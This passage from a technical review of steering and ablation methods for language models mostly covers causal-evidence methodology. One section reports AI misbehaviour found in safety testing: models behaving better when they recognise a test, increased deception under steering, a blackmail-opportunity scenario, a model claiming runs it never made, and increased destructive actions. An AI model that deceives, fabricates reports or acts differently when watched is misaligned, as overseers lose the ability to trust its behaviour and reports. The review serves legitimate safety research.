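- The Stein residual, s, arises because the probe fits a slope across different prompts, while the gradient measures the slope at each prompt. The two can differ if the output responds along a curve. The term is zero if the response is a straight line or the activations follow a normal distribution.
- The omitted-variable term, c, arises because other parts of the activation vary naturally along with the feature, while the intervention changes the feature alone. It also includes edits at tokens that the probe does not read.
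- The edit-gradient covariance, e, arises when the edit is larger on prompts where the model is more sensitive to it. Ablation can have this problem, because it removes more when the feature is more active. Steering with a fixed vector cannot.

The paper gives a small example of each term. The last column below adds the exact effect, found by putting the edited values into F.

| Term | Activation x | Output F | Edit | ρ | α | Exact effect |
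|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| c | Two equal coordinates | Second coordinate | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| e | 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the third example, the probe is exactly right and the gradient estimate is twice as large as it should be. The ablation moves the activation to 0, a value already in the data, so the probe's line passes through the correct answer. The formula explains why the two predictions differ, but it takes an experiment to find out which is closer to the effect of a real intervention.

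### How well gradients predicted real interventions

Guo and colleagues tested both predictions on GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each model. The eleven tasks included naming capital cities, giving antonyms and adding numbers. The table shows the results of ablating one feature at a time on prompts not used to select the features.

| Model | Sign correct, gradient (%) | Sign correct, probe (%) | Correlation with real effect, gradient | Correlation with real effect, probe |
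|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92 | 21 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91 | 22 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93 | 17 | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 35 | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The gradient estimate is clearly better, and in the Gemma models it predicts the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. The probe's accuracy on sign is below the 50% expected from guessing, mostly because the comparison counts a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe reads only the last token, so it predicts no change whenever the feature is inactive there, even if the feature is active earlier in the prompt.

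Probes that average over all the tokens in the prompt are less prone to this problem, but their usefulness depends on the model. Their predictions had the opposite sign to the gradient estimate in about 16% of cases in Llama and 34 to 54% in the other three models, where the worst result was no better than a coin toss.

Gradients are less reliable when the intervention is strong. For very small steering steps, the gradient's estimate had the correct sign for all 380 combinations of feature and task, but those steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. A gradient should predict such small changes almost by definition. When the added push was as large as the feature's highest value in the data, the sign was still correct for about 95% or more of the features that the importance method had selected, but the estimated size was off by more than half for 4 to 24% of them,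 depending on the model. When the push was five times as large, the estimated size was off by more than half for 65 to 74%.

The gradient estimate also becomes less reliable for choosing a feature as the steering push grows. In 28 combinations of model and task, the group checked whether the estimate ranked first the feature with the largest steering response. It did in all 28 when the push was small, in 16 when the push equaled the feature's highest value, and in 5 when the push was five times that value. Random choice would succeed in about 3. Gradients can shorten the list of candidate features, but a developer who intends to steer strongly has to test those candidates at the intended strength.

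Guo and colleagues also used each method to select sets of up to ten features, then ablated them on new prompts. The sets chosen by gradients had larger effects than those chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations. They had larger effects than those chosen by the importance method in 23, but the difference was not statistically clear, and in Gemma-2-2B the importance method's sets had larger effects on average. This comparison measures how much ablation changes the answer's log-probability and ignores its other effects on the model.

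Testing features one at a time can also miss a role that several features share, as it can with other components. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes three features in Qwen3-1.7B that could substitute for one another. Strongly suppressing all three at once removed the content from recipes and tyre instructions, leaving only the grammatical structure.

### Predicting the strength a feature needs

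Once a developer has chosen a feature, finding the right steering strength usually takes a series of trials. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tried to predict it from the SAE's decoder directions alone. For each feature, they tested eight strengths from 0.25 to 20 to find the smallest one that raised the model's refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts.

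The predictors measure how close a feature's decoder direction is to those of other features. One is its cosine similarity with the nearest other direction. The other, neighbour density, is its average cosine similarity with the 50 nearest. If two directions have a cosine similarity of c, a push of strength a along one is also a push of about a·c along the other. When the neighbours also promote refusal, their contributions add up and a weaker push is enough.

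Features in crowded areas did tend to need less strength in the Gemma and Llama models. The rank correlation between neighbour density and required strength was strongest at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, at −0.546. It was between −0.29 and −0.51 in most tests on Gemma-2-2B and about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-8B showed no relationship among the features that reached the threshold, and those that never reached it tended to be in more crowded areas, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

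These scores rank features but do not predict how strongly to change each one. A regression on them explained almost none of the variation in the strength required, partly because the set of strengths was coarse. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, 87 of the 88 features that worked needed a strength of 2, 3 or 5. The refusal detector was also unreliable, because it searched for stock phrases and missed more than 40% of the refusals that an independent judge identified.

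The neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as those of hard-to-steer features. This supports the proposed mechanism, but it also suggests that crowding helps only when the neighbours serve the same goal. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) deliberately combines similar features and reports better steering. For a concept with unrelated neighbours, crowding might instead increase side effects. Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects and tested only refusal.

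Comparisons between SAE edits, like comparisons with random directions, depend on whether the edits are matched by length or by KL divergence. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show this in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, using a fixed group of features in Llama-3.1-8B. They patched the features' values between sentences to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". They then recalculated the values with another method that reconstructed the activations at least as well, and rescaled the new edit to match the original.

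The original edit switched the answer in 175 of 304 cases. When the new edit had the same total length, 11 of those switches disappeared and one new one appeared. When it had the same KL divergence from the unedited model, every outcome was the same as with the original edit. On a small set of sentences testing "himself" and "herself", however, matching the length separately at each token came closer to the original effect than matching the KL divergence did.

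### Controlling false discoveries with knockoffs

Searching thousands of features for an association with some behaviour can also produce many false positives. In an SAE with 32,768 features, a test with a 5% false positive rate would flag about 1,600 even if none had a real association. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses knockoffs, a statistical method that limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of selected features that are false positives.

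The method creates an artificial copy of each feature, called a knockoff. The copies have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals do, but the procedure that generates them never uses the labels. It has three further steps:

1. Train one classifier to predict the label from the features and their knockoffs together.
2. For each feature, compute W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|. If the feature adds no information about the label, W is equally likely to be positive or negative.
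3. Select every feature with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest threshold that satisfies (1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

The strongly negative values serve as an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to chance, and q is the target rate.

Enkhbayar applied this to the sentiment of 4,096 sentences from film reviews, using an SAE for Pythia-70M, a very small model. He kept the 512 features with the highest average values and set q to 0.1. The method selected 129 of them, at a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or less.

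The guarantee is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, so more than 10% of these particular 129 features could be false discoveries. It also requires the knockoffs to match the features' true distribution. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, while SAE features are never negative and are often exactly zero. A feature can carry real information and still fall short of the threshold, so the result does not establish the paper's suggestion that the other 383 features are noise. The restriction to 512 features had also excluded rarely active ones before the test, and some of those might have been good candidates.

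Even if applied perfectly, the method would show only that a feature is associated with the label after accounting for the other features. The paper reports no interventions. It computes W from observed activations and labels, and Guo and colleagues show that this kind of evidence cannot determine an intervention's effect. Changing one of the 129 features might make the model's text more positive, more negative or no different.

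## Testing whether the model itself uses the chosen site

An intervention can change a model's behaviour through a direction the model does not normally use to produce that behaviour, such as the coordinate in Guo, Li and Chen's proof that was zero on every observed prompt.

Whether the model itself uses the chosen site may not matter to a developer who only wants a different output, but it matters more when the aim is to remove a harmful behaviour. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, point out that an edit might suppress a behaviour by a route the model does not use and leave the model's own route in place. They did not test this, but they measured how often an intervention does more than the model itself does at the same site.

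### How part of an activation can have more effect than the whole

To find out which part of an activation carries a concept, researchers often use distributed alignment search (DAS), a form of activation patching that learns what to copy:

1. The researcher collects pairs of inputs with different expected next words. A positive film review might lead to "great" (the base input) and a negative one to "terrible" (the source input).
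2. For a direction d of length one, the researcher replaces only the part of the base activation that lies along d. If Δ is the source activation minus the base activation, the result is h′ = h + (d·Δ)d.
3. Training adjusts d, which is the same for all pairs, until the patched model tends to answer "terrible".

The usual training objective, cross-entropy, improves whenever "terrible" becomes more probable, so it keeps rewarding a larger effect. Researchers tend to treat a larger effect as stronger evidence that the direction carries the concept. But on CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 tasks, mostly about grammar, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as copying the whole activation, even though the whole activation contains every part that DAS could select.

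Tanyel and Ayvaz explain this with a first-order approximation, which treats the output as changing linearly with the activation. Let z be the log odds of "terrible" against "great", and let w be the gradient of z. Copying the part along d then changes z by

e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ).

For a complete set of perpendicular directions d₁, d₂, …, these effects add up to the effect of copying the whole activation:

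Σ (w·dⱼ)(dⱼ·Δ) = w·Δ.

One part can therefore exceed the whole only if the remaining parts together push the output back.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, from which the model computes z = 3x₁ − 2x₂, and switching from the base input to the source input raises both coordinates by 1. Copying only the first coordinate from the source changes z by 3, and copying only the second changes it by −2, so copying both changes it by 1. A researcher who copied only the first would therefore measure three times the effect that the model itself passes on. The measured effect is too large because the second coordinate keeps its base value while the first changes, and neither input produces that combination.

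The possible excess depends on the angle θ between w and Δ. If all pairs share the same w, the largest effect of any single direction, relative to the whole, is

½(1 + 1/cos θ).

In the example, θ is 78.7° and the maximum is 3.05, so the first coordinate is nearly the most inflated choice. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a similar angle in real models, with a median of 79.7° just before the output layer on tasks with two possible answers. For that angle, the formula gives a maximum of 3.3.

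### What changed when only the training objective changed

At the last token of the final layer, copying the whole activation has the same effect as switching the input, because the output depends on nothing else. That effect serves as a reference value that requires no training. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS there in 14 models with between 124 million and 32 billion weights. With cross-entropy, the learned direction's effect exceeded the reference in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and the median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the reference, depending on the model. They also trained from the same initial directions with a squared error minimized when the effect equalled the reference, and the typical effect was then within about 3% of it.

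Most sites in a model carry only part of the effect of switching the input. For the film review in a small Qwen model, copying the whole activation at the word "cherished" in layer 10 produced 9% of the full effect, while the learned direction produced 86%. Across six small models, the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites.

At these sites, training with squared error removed the excess only when the target was the effect of the whole activation at the same site. The learned direction's effect then stayed close to that target. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead used the full effect of switching the input as the target, the learned direction's effect exceeded the whole activation's by almost as much as with cross-entropy. A direction trained to have a certain effect can be expected to have it, so the close match does not validate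 the direction. These results do mean that the size of a learned effect is weak evidence about the model.

Much of the excess inside the models involved attention. Editing along a learned direction can make the final token attend more to the edited position than copying the whole activation does. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their values from the unedited run, 58% of the total excess disappeared, whereas copying whole activations kept 90% of its effect.

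Copying only the part of the activation along the mean difference, which involves no training on the output, had roughly the same effect as copying the whole activation. This is reassuring for developers who use the mean difference, but the experiments only tested copying between runs, so the numbers do not carry over to steering or ablation.

### A three-step check for learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing every learned effect with whole-state patching, meaning a copy of the entire activation at the same site:

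1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching, with a confidence interval. Some sites matter only in combination, so they test the site alone and together with one other part of the sentence at the same layer, and use whichever adds more.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above one, attribute the excess to the training objective and do not count it as further evidence about the site.
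3. If whole-state patching has no clear effect but the learned direction does, do not conclude that the model uses the site.

They also repeat the learned intervention with attention held fixed, to see how much of the effect depends on attention. The whole check takes at most five runs of the model per test pair. The table shows the results for the film review, with each effect given as a multiple of the effect of switching the input.

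| Site | Learned direction | Whole activation | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | No excess |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | Large excess, mostly through attention |
| Last token, final layer | 2.98 | 1.00 | Large excess, none of it through attention |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | About 0 | No evidence that the model uses the site |

The third row nearly matches the case where a part contributes 3 and the remainder contributes −2. The check can miss a site that works only together with two or more others. It also measures only the size of an effect, so a ratio of one doesn't prove that the direction represents the concept.

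### Removing a direction to see whether the behaviour falls

Adding a direction tests whether it can produce a behaviour. A necessity test removes the direction and measures how much the behaviour falls, to see whether the behaviour depends on it. An independent researcher compared detection, steering and removal for refusal and sycophancy, using mean differences and trained probes. Steering worked in every model and for both behaviours, but removal often did not.

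| Model and behaviour | After removing the mean difference | After removing the probe direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | Fell | Fell |
| Gemma 2, refusal | Rose by 3 points | Fell |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | Fell | No clear change |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | Did not fall | Did not fall in three of four versions |

The researcher's explanation is that the two groups of examples can differ in more than the behaviour. If the harmful requests are also more formal or longer, the mean difference contains formality and length as well. Removing it may then delete mainly those properties and leave the cause of the refusals in place. The proposed protocol tries to correct for this:

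1. Compute the mean difference. Then compute it again after removing the direction along which examples with the same label vary most.
2. If the cosine between the two versions is at least 0.80, keep the original. Otherwise, use the corrected one.
3. Remove the chosen direction at every token and compute a 95% confidence interval for the change in the behaviour.
4. Accept the direction only if the whole interval lies on the expected side of zero.

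In Gemma, the cosine was 0.54, and removing the corrected direction lowered refusal by 17 points. The researcher applied the protocol to 22 cases from four model families. In 17 of them, there was a direction whose removal reduced the behaviour, and the protocol accepted one. It raised an alarm in the other five, where there was no such direction.

That perfect score is weak evidence for two reasons. Step 4 is itself the removal test, so the alarms provide little evidence about whether the cosine predicts anything. The 0.80 threshold also comes from the same 22 cases. Their cosines formed two clusters, one ending at about 0.55 and the other starting at 0.92, so any threshold in between would have given the same result. The researcher is least confident that 0.80 will work for other behaviours.

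If removing a representation doesn't change the model's behavior, the model may still use it, because later layers may rebuild what the developer removed. A change in behavior may come from general damage to the model, so the developer also needs to compare the result with removing a random direction and test for side effects.

### Using only values the model produces itself

Steering and ablation can both put a feature at a value it rarely takes in ordinary use. Che and Li, whose feature for unfamiliar names affected abstention only when they pushed it beyond its normal range, therefore propose three tests that use only values from natural inputs:

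- Installation copies a feature's value from an input that shows the behaviour into a matched input that does not.
- Removal copies the value in the opposite direction.
- Rescue disturbs an earlier part of the model so that the behaviour changes, then restores only the feature's natural value at a later layer and measures how much of the change it reverses.

Installation and removal are fractions of the natural difference in behaviour between the matched inputs, and rescue is a fraction of the change caused by the disturbance. The first row of the table covers a set of 147 SAE features that help a very small model choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". The other rows cover whether a model declines to answer questions about unknown entities.

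| What they edited | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Mean difference, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Mean difference, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not run |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not run |

The verb features pass all three tests. The two entity features account for little of the difference in abstention, and none of their four effects is statistically distinguishable from zero.

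Llama abstained 45 percentage points more often on questions about unknown entities than on matched questions about known ones. Installing the "unknown" value along the mean-difference direction reproduced about 40 of those points, while removing it eliminated only about 3. A developer who wants Llama to abstain more could therefore use this direction at natural strength, but one who wants it to abstain less would gain almost nothing by resetting the value along it. In Gemma, removing the value was more effective than installing it. A developer should therefore run the test that matches the planned change.

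Che and Li also used whole-state patching as a reference. Asking about an entity by its common name instead of a rare alias raised Gemma's accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole activation from the common name to the alias recovered 10.6 points, so the site carries the relevant information. Copying only the value of the known-entity feature changed accuracy by −0.2 points.

The effect of removing a direction also depends on where it is removed. Setting a refusal direction to the value it takes on requests the model answers, at one layer and one token, lowered refusal by 6 points. Ablating the same direction at every layer and token lowered refusal by 45 points. A necessity test at a single site can therefore badly understate how much the model relies on a direction.

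The method of writing a value into the model can also affect the result. For the verb features, Che and Li compared the usual edit along the decoder directions with one that matched the requested feature values more closely. The closer match scored 0.80 on installation and 0.56 on rescue, compared with 0.95 and 0.88 for the usual edit. Later layers take the residual stream as input, not the SAE's feature values, and the two edits change the stream differently.

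### Steering in safety tests before release

Developers also use interventions to interpret their own safety tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic has therefore steered its models against their internal representation of being tested and checked whether they behave worse. In Claude Opus 4.7, this increased deception more than it had in earlier models. Awareness of the test may have been holding deception back, or the steering may have increased deception in some other way.

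The UK's AI Security Institute repeated the method on GLM-5, an open-weight model, in a test that gives the model an opportunity for blackmail. According to the news site gentic.news, steering with a vector about shelf placement changed the blackmail rate as much as steering with one about evaluations. If so, a change in the blackmail rate after steering against test awareness is not good evidence that test awareness caused it. The shelf vector is a stricter control than a random direction because it represents something the model distinguishes in ordinary text.

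Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by training a model to behave in a known way when deployed. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to add type hints, a kind of annotation in Python code, when it is being evaluated but not when it is deployed. Steering made it act as though it were deployed, even during an evaluation. Because the researchers had trained in this difference, they could check whether the steered model behaved as it would in deployment. Evaluation awareness may work differently in models without this training.

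Steering can also change tendencies that have no obvious connection to the vector's label. *White-Box Interpretability* summarises Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, in which steering with vectors for positive emotions reduced the model's deliberation and increased destructive actions. Anthropic also found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during later training, so a rise in a feature's activation between two versions of a model doesn't by itself explain a change in behaviour.

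Reading a model's internals without changing them does not show whether the model uses what was read. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results from a tool that translates activations into sentences. An early version of the model had written that one game strategy won "in my runs", although it had run nothing, and the translations described the passage as fabricated. In other transcripts, the translations suggested that the model had decided on a harmful action before it reasoned about whether to take it. Researchers would have to intervene on such an internal decision to show that it caused the action.

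### How much of the mechanism a developer has to understand

Researchers disagree about how much of this causal evidence an intervention needs. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that each claim should match its evidence. Observations support claims about association, and interventions support claims about average effects over a set of prompts. They argue that it is largely impossible, without controlled supervision, to verify what a model would have produced on a particular prompt under an intervention nobody ran. By this standard, removing a refusal direction on 100 prompts supports little more than a claim about average refusal on those prompts.

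In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the Lee who led the unlearning experiments with planted facts) ask for explanations that are reproducible, falsifiable and able to predict behaviour under new conditions. They imagine a translation model trained on data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that leads to masculine words could represent either "doctor" or "male", since both fit the training data. Suppressing the neuron to remove a bias about doctors would make sense if it represents "doctor". If it represents "male", suppressing it would damage the model's ability to translate sentences that state a person's gender. They also cite a refusal feature that researchers found in chat conversations but that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

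The other side puts usefulness first. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, announced that the company's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. The team now judges its progress by proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a real safety goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes the same shift in his team's work. On this view, a steering vector that works reliably on held-out tests has proved useful even if nobody can fully explain it. The strongest argument for this view is that explanations can seem convincing without helping anyone improve a model, whereas a measured result on a relevant task is harder to fake.

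*Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the shift but warns, citing Goodhart's law, that the more researchers optimise a proxy, the more likely it is to drift away from the goal it stands for. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes further and argues that optimising the metric crowds out understanding. One of its examples is tools that translate activations into sentences, which can produce false accounts of the thoughts a developer hopes to monitor.

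Orgad and colleagues take a position between the two. They want interpretability methods to beat ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, because comparing interpretability methods only with one another is too lenient a test. They also want evidence that changing the identified component alters the intended computation. They accept that exploratory research need not have an immediate use.

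The appropriate standard depends on the claim. Held-out tests can show that steering makes a model abstain more on questions like those tested, which may be all a developer needs. But the claim that awareness of a test was holding deception back is about causes, so held-out tests can't establish it. When the inputs change, a developer needs new tests, even with good test scores and a causal explanation from the old inputs. The explanation can suggest which tests to run. For example, a developer who knows that the translation neuron might represent "doctor" or "male" can try sentences about women who are doctors.

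## Predicting and measuring side effects

Ong, Sim and colleagues found in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* that steering Gemma-3-4B towards minimal answers also makes it give fewer examples and take less initiative. A developer who only wanted shorter text might not think to test for these changes. Researchers have therefore measured side effects across dozens of behaviours at once and tried to predict them before steering the model.

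### How steering one behaviour changes the others

Ong and colleagues studied 67 behaviours, from empathy and citing sources to detecting harmful intent, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each behaviour they computed a mean difference from about 50 pairs of prompts. They added it at one middle layer, at every token of the prompt and the answer. Between 47 and 52 of the directions, depending on the model, reliably changed their own behaviour. The group steered with those and measured the effects on all 67 behaviours:

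1. For each direction, they found the widest range of strengths at which the text stayed coherent. The range runs from a push against the behaviour to a push towards it.
2. They generated four answers at each of five strengths, for 96 prompts. The prompts gave different behaviours an occasion to appear. They included vague requests ("Book me a flight"), broken code and angry customers.
3. Another language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.
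4. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores for behaviour j as the strength of direction i increased. The average slope over the prompts is the entry M(i, j) of a cross-effect matrix.

Multiplying an entry by the width of the range gives the total change in score. The matrix took about 128,000 answers per model.

After correction for the number of tests, 33% of the tested pairs showed a significant effect in Gemma-3-4B and about 50% in the other two models. Steering one behaviour therefore changed 22 to 33 others on average. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. One of the largest effects came from steering Gemma-3-4B towards clear explanations of policy, which raised its initiative by 1.09 points. These figures compare the two ends of the steering range, so steering an unsteered model in one direction would produce roughly half the change.

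A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. Directions that make the model's answers more elaborate tend to raise initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching, while directions that make them terse tend to lower all three. But about half of the significant effects lie mostly outside this pattern. In the Gemma models, these include most of the effects on safety behaviours, so checking only whether answers have become longer or shorter would miss many of them.

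The matrix is fairly reproducible. Matrices computed from two halves of the prompts had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86. The scores are less certain. A second language model's scores agreed closely with the first's, but when one of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing the scores, the ratings met the preset standard of agreement on only four.

### Why similar directions can have opposite effects

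A common safety check compares a new steering direction with the directions for behaviours the developer wants to protect, usually by cosine similarity. Any such score is symmetric, so it has to predict that steering along direction A affects behaviour B as much as steering along direction B affects behaviour A.

The side effect of steering often depends on which of two traits is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A similarity score predicts the same sign in both directions, so it is wrong about one of them. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had opposite signs, a total of 187 pairs across the three models. Ong and colleagues could check 182 of these with a stricter test, which confirmed all but 8.

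The signs can be opposite because the direction that produces a behaviour can differ from the direction that later layers or a probe read it from.

| Behaviour | Steering direction | Readout direction |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 1) |

Steering towards A changes the readout of B by 1. Steering towards B changes the readout of A by 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The cosine between the two steering directions is 0.6 in both cases.

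In the real matrices, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in effects on behaviours left out of the fit. The best of several refined versions of this measure explained 23%. The best version differed between models, so a developer would need the measured matrix to choose one.

The same example shows why low similarity to a refusal direction is not evidence of safety. If A is refusal, a push along (0, 1) has a cosine of zero with A's steering direction but still lowers the readout of A by 1. If the similarity check worked, directions more similar to the refusal direction would raise refusal more. Ong and colleagues found correlations between similarity and the change in refusal of −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 in the three models. None was distinguishable from zero, and the confidence intervals exclude any correlation above 0.19.

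### Forecasting effects from unsteered text

The group's own forecast treats steering and reading separately. It needs only 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers per model, along with their scores and activations:

1. For each behaviour j, train a linear probe r(j) that predicts the behaviour's score from the activation four or five layers after the steering layer.
2. Train a linear map W that predicts this later activation from the activation at the steering layer.
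3. Carry the steering direction v(i) forward through the map and read the result with the probe:

predicted effect of i on j = r(j) · W v(i).

The forecast depends on the order of i and j, so it can predict a positive effect of i on j and a negative effect of j on i, or the reverse. It needs only a probe for a behaviour, so it can also cover behaviours that nobody has managed to steer.

To test the forecast, the group predicted the effects of each steering direction without using any of that direction's measured effects. The table shows the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects for the 37 to 46 behaviours that probes could detect reliably.

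| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Probe without the map | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| Probe with the map | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Probe applied to the real shift after steering | 0.327 | 0.447 | 0.343 |
| Effects copied from the most similar measured direction | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |
| Ceiling set by measurement noise | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

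The forecast beats cosine similarity but falls far short of the ceiling. Most of the error comes from the probes, since giving them the real shift instead of the predicted one helps little. It is a known problem that a probe can detect a behaviour well in ordinary text but respond incorrectly to an artificial shift. If a developer has already measured other directions in the same model, it is more accurate to assume that a new direction will have the same effects as the most similar one.

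The forecast also does poorly at identifying the largest effects. Some behaviours are easy to disturb whatever direction the developer steers in. When Ong and colleagues ranked behaviours by their average sensitivity, 42 to 54% of the top five were among the largest tenth of real effects, compared with 25 to 34% for the forecast. But that ranking requires a measured matrix.

### What the error rate means for approving an intervention

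In Ong and colleagues' main result, the forecast flagged the tenth of effects with the largest predicted size and correctly predicted whether the behaviour would rise or fall in 68%, 78% and 71% of them. Always guessing the more common direction would be right in 50 to 58%. Cosine similarity was right for 66%, 75% and 67% of the effects it flagged, and in a matched comparison the difference between the two methods was within the margin of error. The forecast's advantage over cosine similarity is clearer in ranking effects than in predicting their direction.

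For a developer deciding whether to approve a direction, a tenth of the predictions amounts to about four flagged behaviours. If errors were independent, the chance that all four predicted signs are right would be between 0.68⁴ and 0.78⁴, or 21 to 37%. A forecast that all four changes are harmless would therefore probably contain a mistake.

The missed effects are a bigger problem. The flagged tenth of predictions contained only 18 to 23% of the largest tenth of real effects. A typical direction has about four effects of that size, and the forecast flags fewer than one of them. The predicted sign is correct for 90 to 97% of the large effects that are flagged, but the developer cannot tell in advance which flagged effects will be large. Flagging half of all predictions catches 62 to 69% of the large effects, but the developer then has to test half of the behaviours.

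The forecast is not especially good for safety either. On four core safety behaviours, its average rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.175 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.232 in Qwen, though these estimates are noisy because they cover only four behaviours. A warning from the forecast is a reason to test that behaviour first, but behaviours without a warning should still be tested.

The map may be more useful for comparing candidate directions. The length of W v(i) ranked directions by their total side effects with correlations of 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65. These fell to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56 after accounting for differences in steering strength, and the lowest, for Gemma-3-4B, was no longer significant. A developer with several directions that work equally well could start with the one that has the shortest W v(i), and so the smallest predicted side effects.

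### How steering compares with prompting

A side effect may be worth accepting if no other method achieves the same result with less damage. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The task was to work one of 500 concepts into answers to ordinary instructions. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept.

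They measured side effects with eleven metrics, which cover fluency, relevance, knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness, social bias and the handling of harmful and harmless requests. For each metric, they divided the loss relative to the unsteered model by the metric's full range, and then averaged:

composite side effect = (1/11) Σ (loss on metric k / range of metric k).

No activation method produced stronger concept expression than the prompting baseline without a larger composite side effect. The baseline used a short instruction that another language model had written for each concept. A-PSR, one of the strongest activation methods, learns both a direction and a rule that adjusts the strength at each token. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Some activation methods did better than prompting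 on individual metrics.

Methods that train an intervention generally had a better trade-off than simpler methods such as the mean difference. Yang and colleagues also saw this gap when they steered the smaller model on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows changes on scales from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Fluency lost, English | Fluency lost, other languages |
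|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

The mean difference worked equally well in the other languages but did more than twice the damage. A developer who checked only the intended effect on new inputs would have missed the extra damage.

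The composite score is limited because it weights all eleven metrics equally, and gains on one can cancel losses on another. The concepts also came from a list of SAE features, and the task of inserting a topic into unrelated answers is unusual and well suited to a written instruction.

Whether steering works better than prompting depends on the behaviour. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering scored slightly higher than prompting on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 out of 100) but far lower on imitating public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1). They suggest that steering can amplify a tendency the model already has but cannot easily supply the knowledge a role requires. Steering also lowered the average relevance of the answers to 44.0, compared with about 80 for prompting, though the steering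 average includes all trials, not just those at the best steering strengths.

### Finding a usable range of strengths

Side effects grow with strength, but not in proportion to it. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. For a small steering strength a, they prove that its average prediction loss rises by

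ΔL ≈ ½Va²,

where V measures how unevenly the steering vector changes the scores of different tokens. There is no term in a alone, so a weak push costs very little, and doubling it quadruples the cost. The probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve, which rises and then levels off. Between the two there can be a range where the concept is clearly present and the loss is still small.

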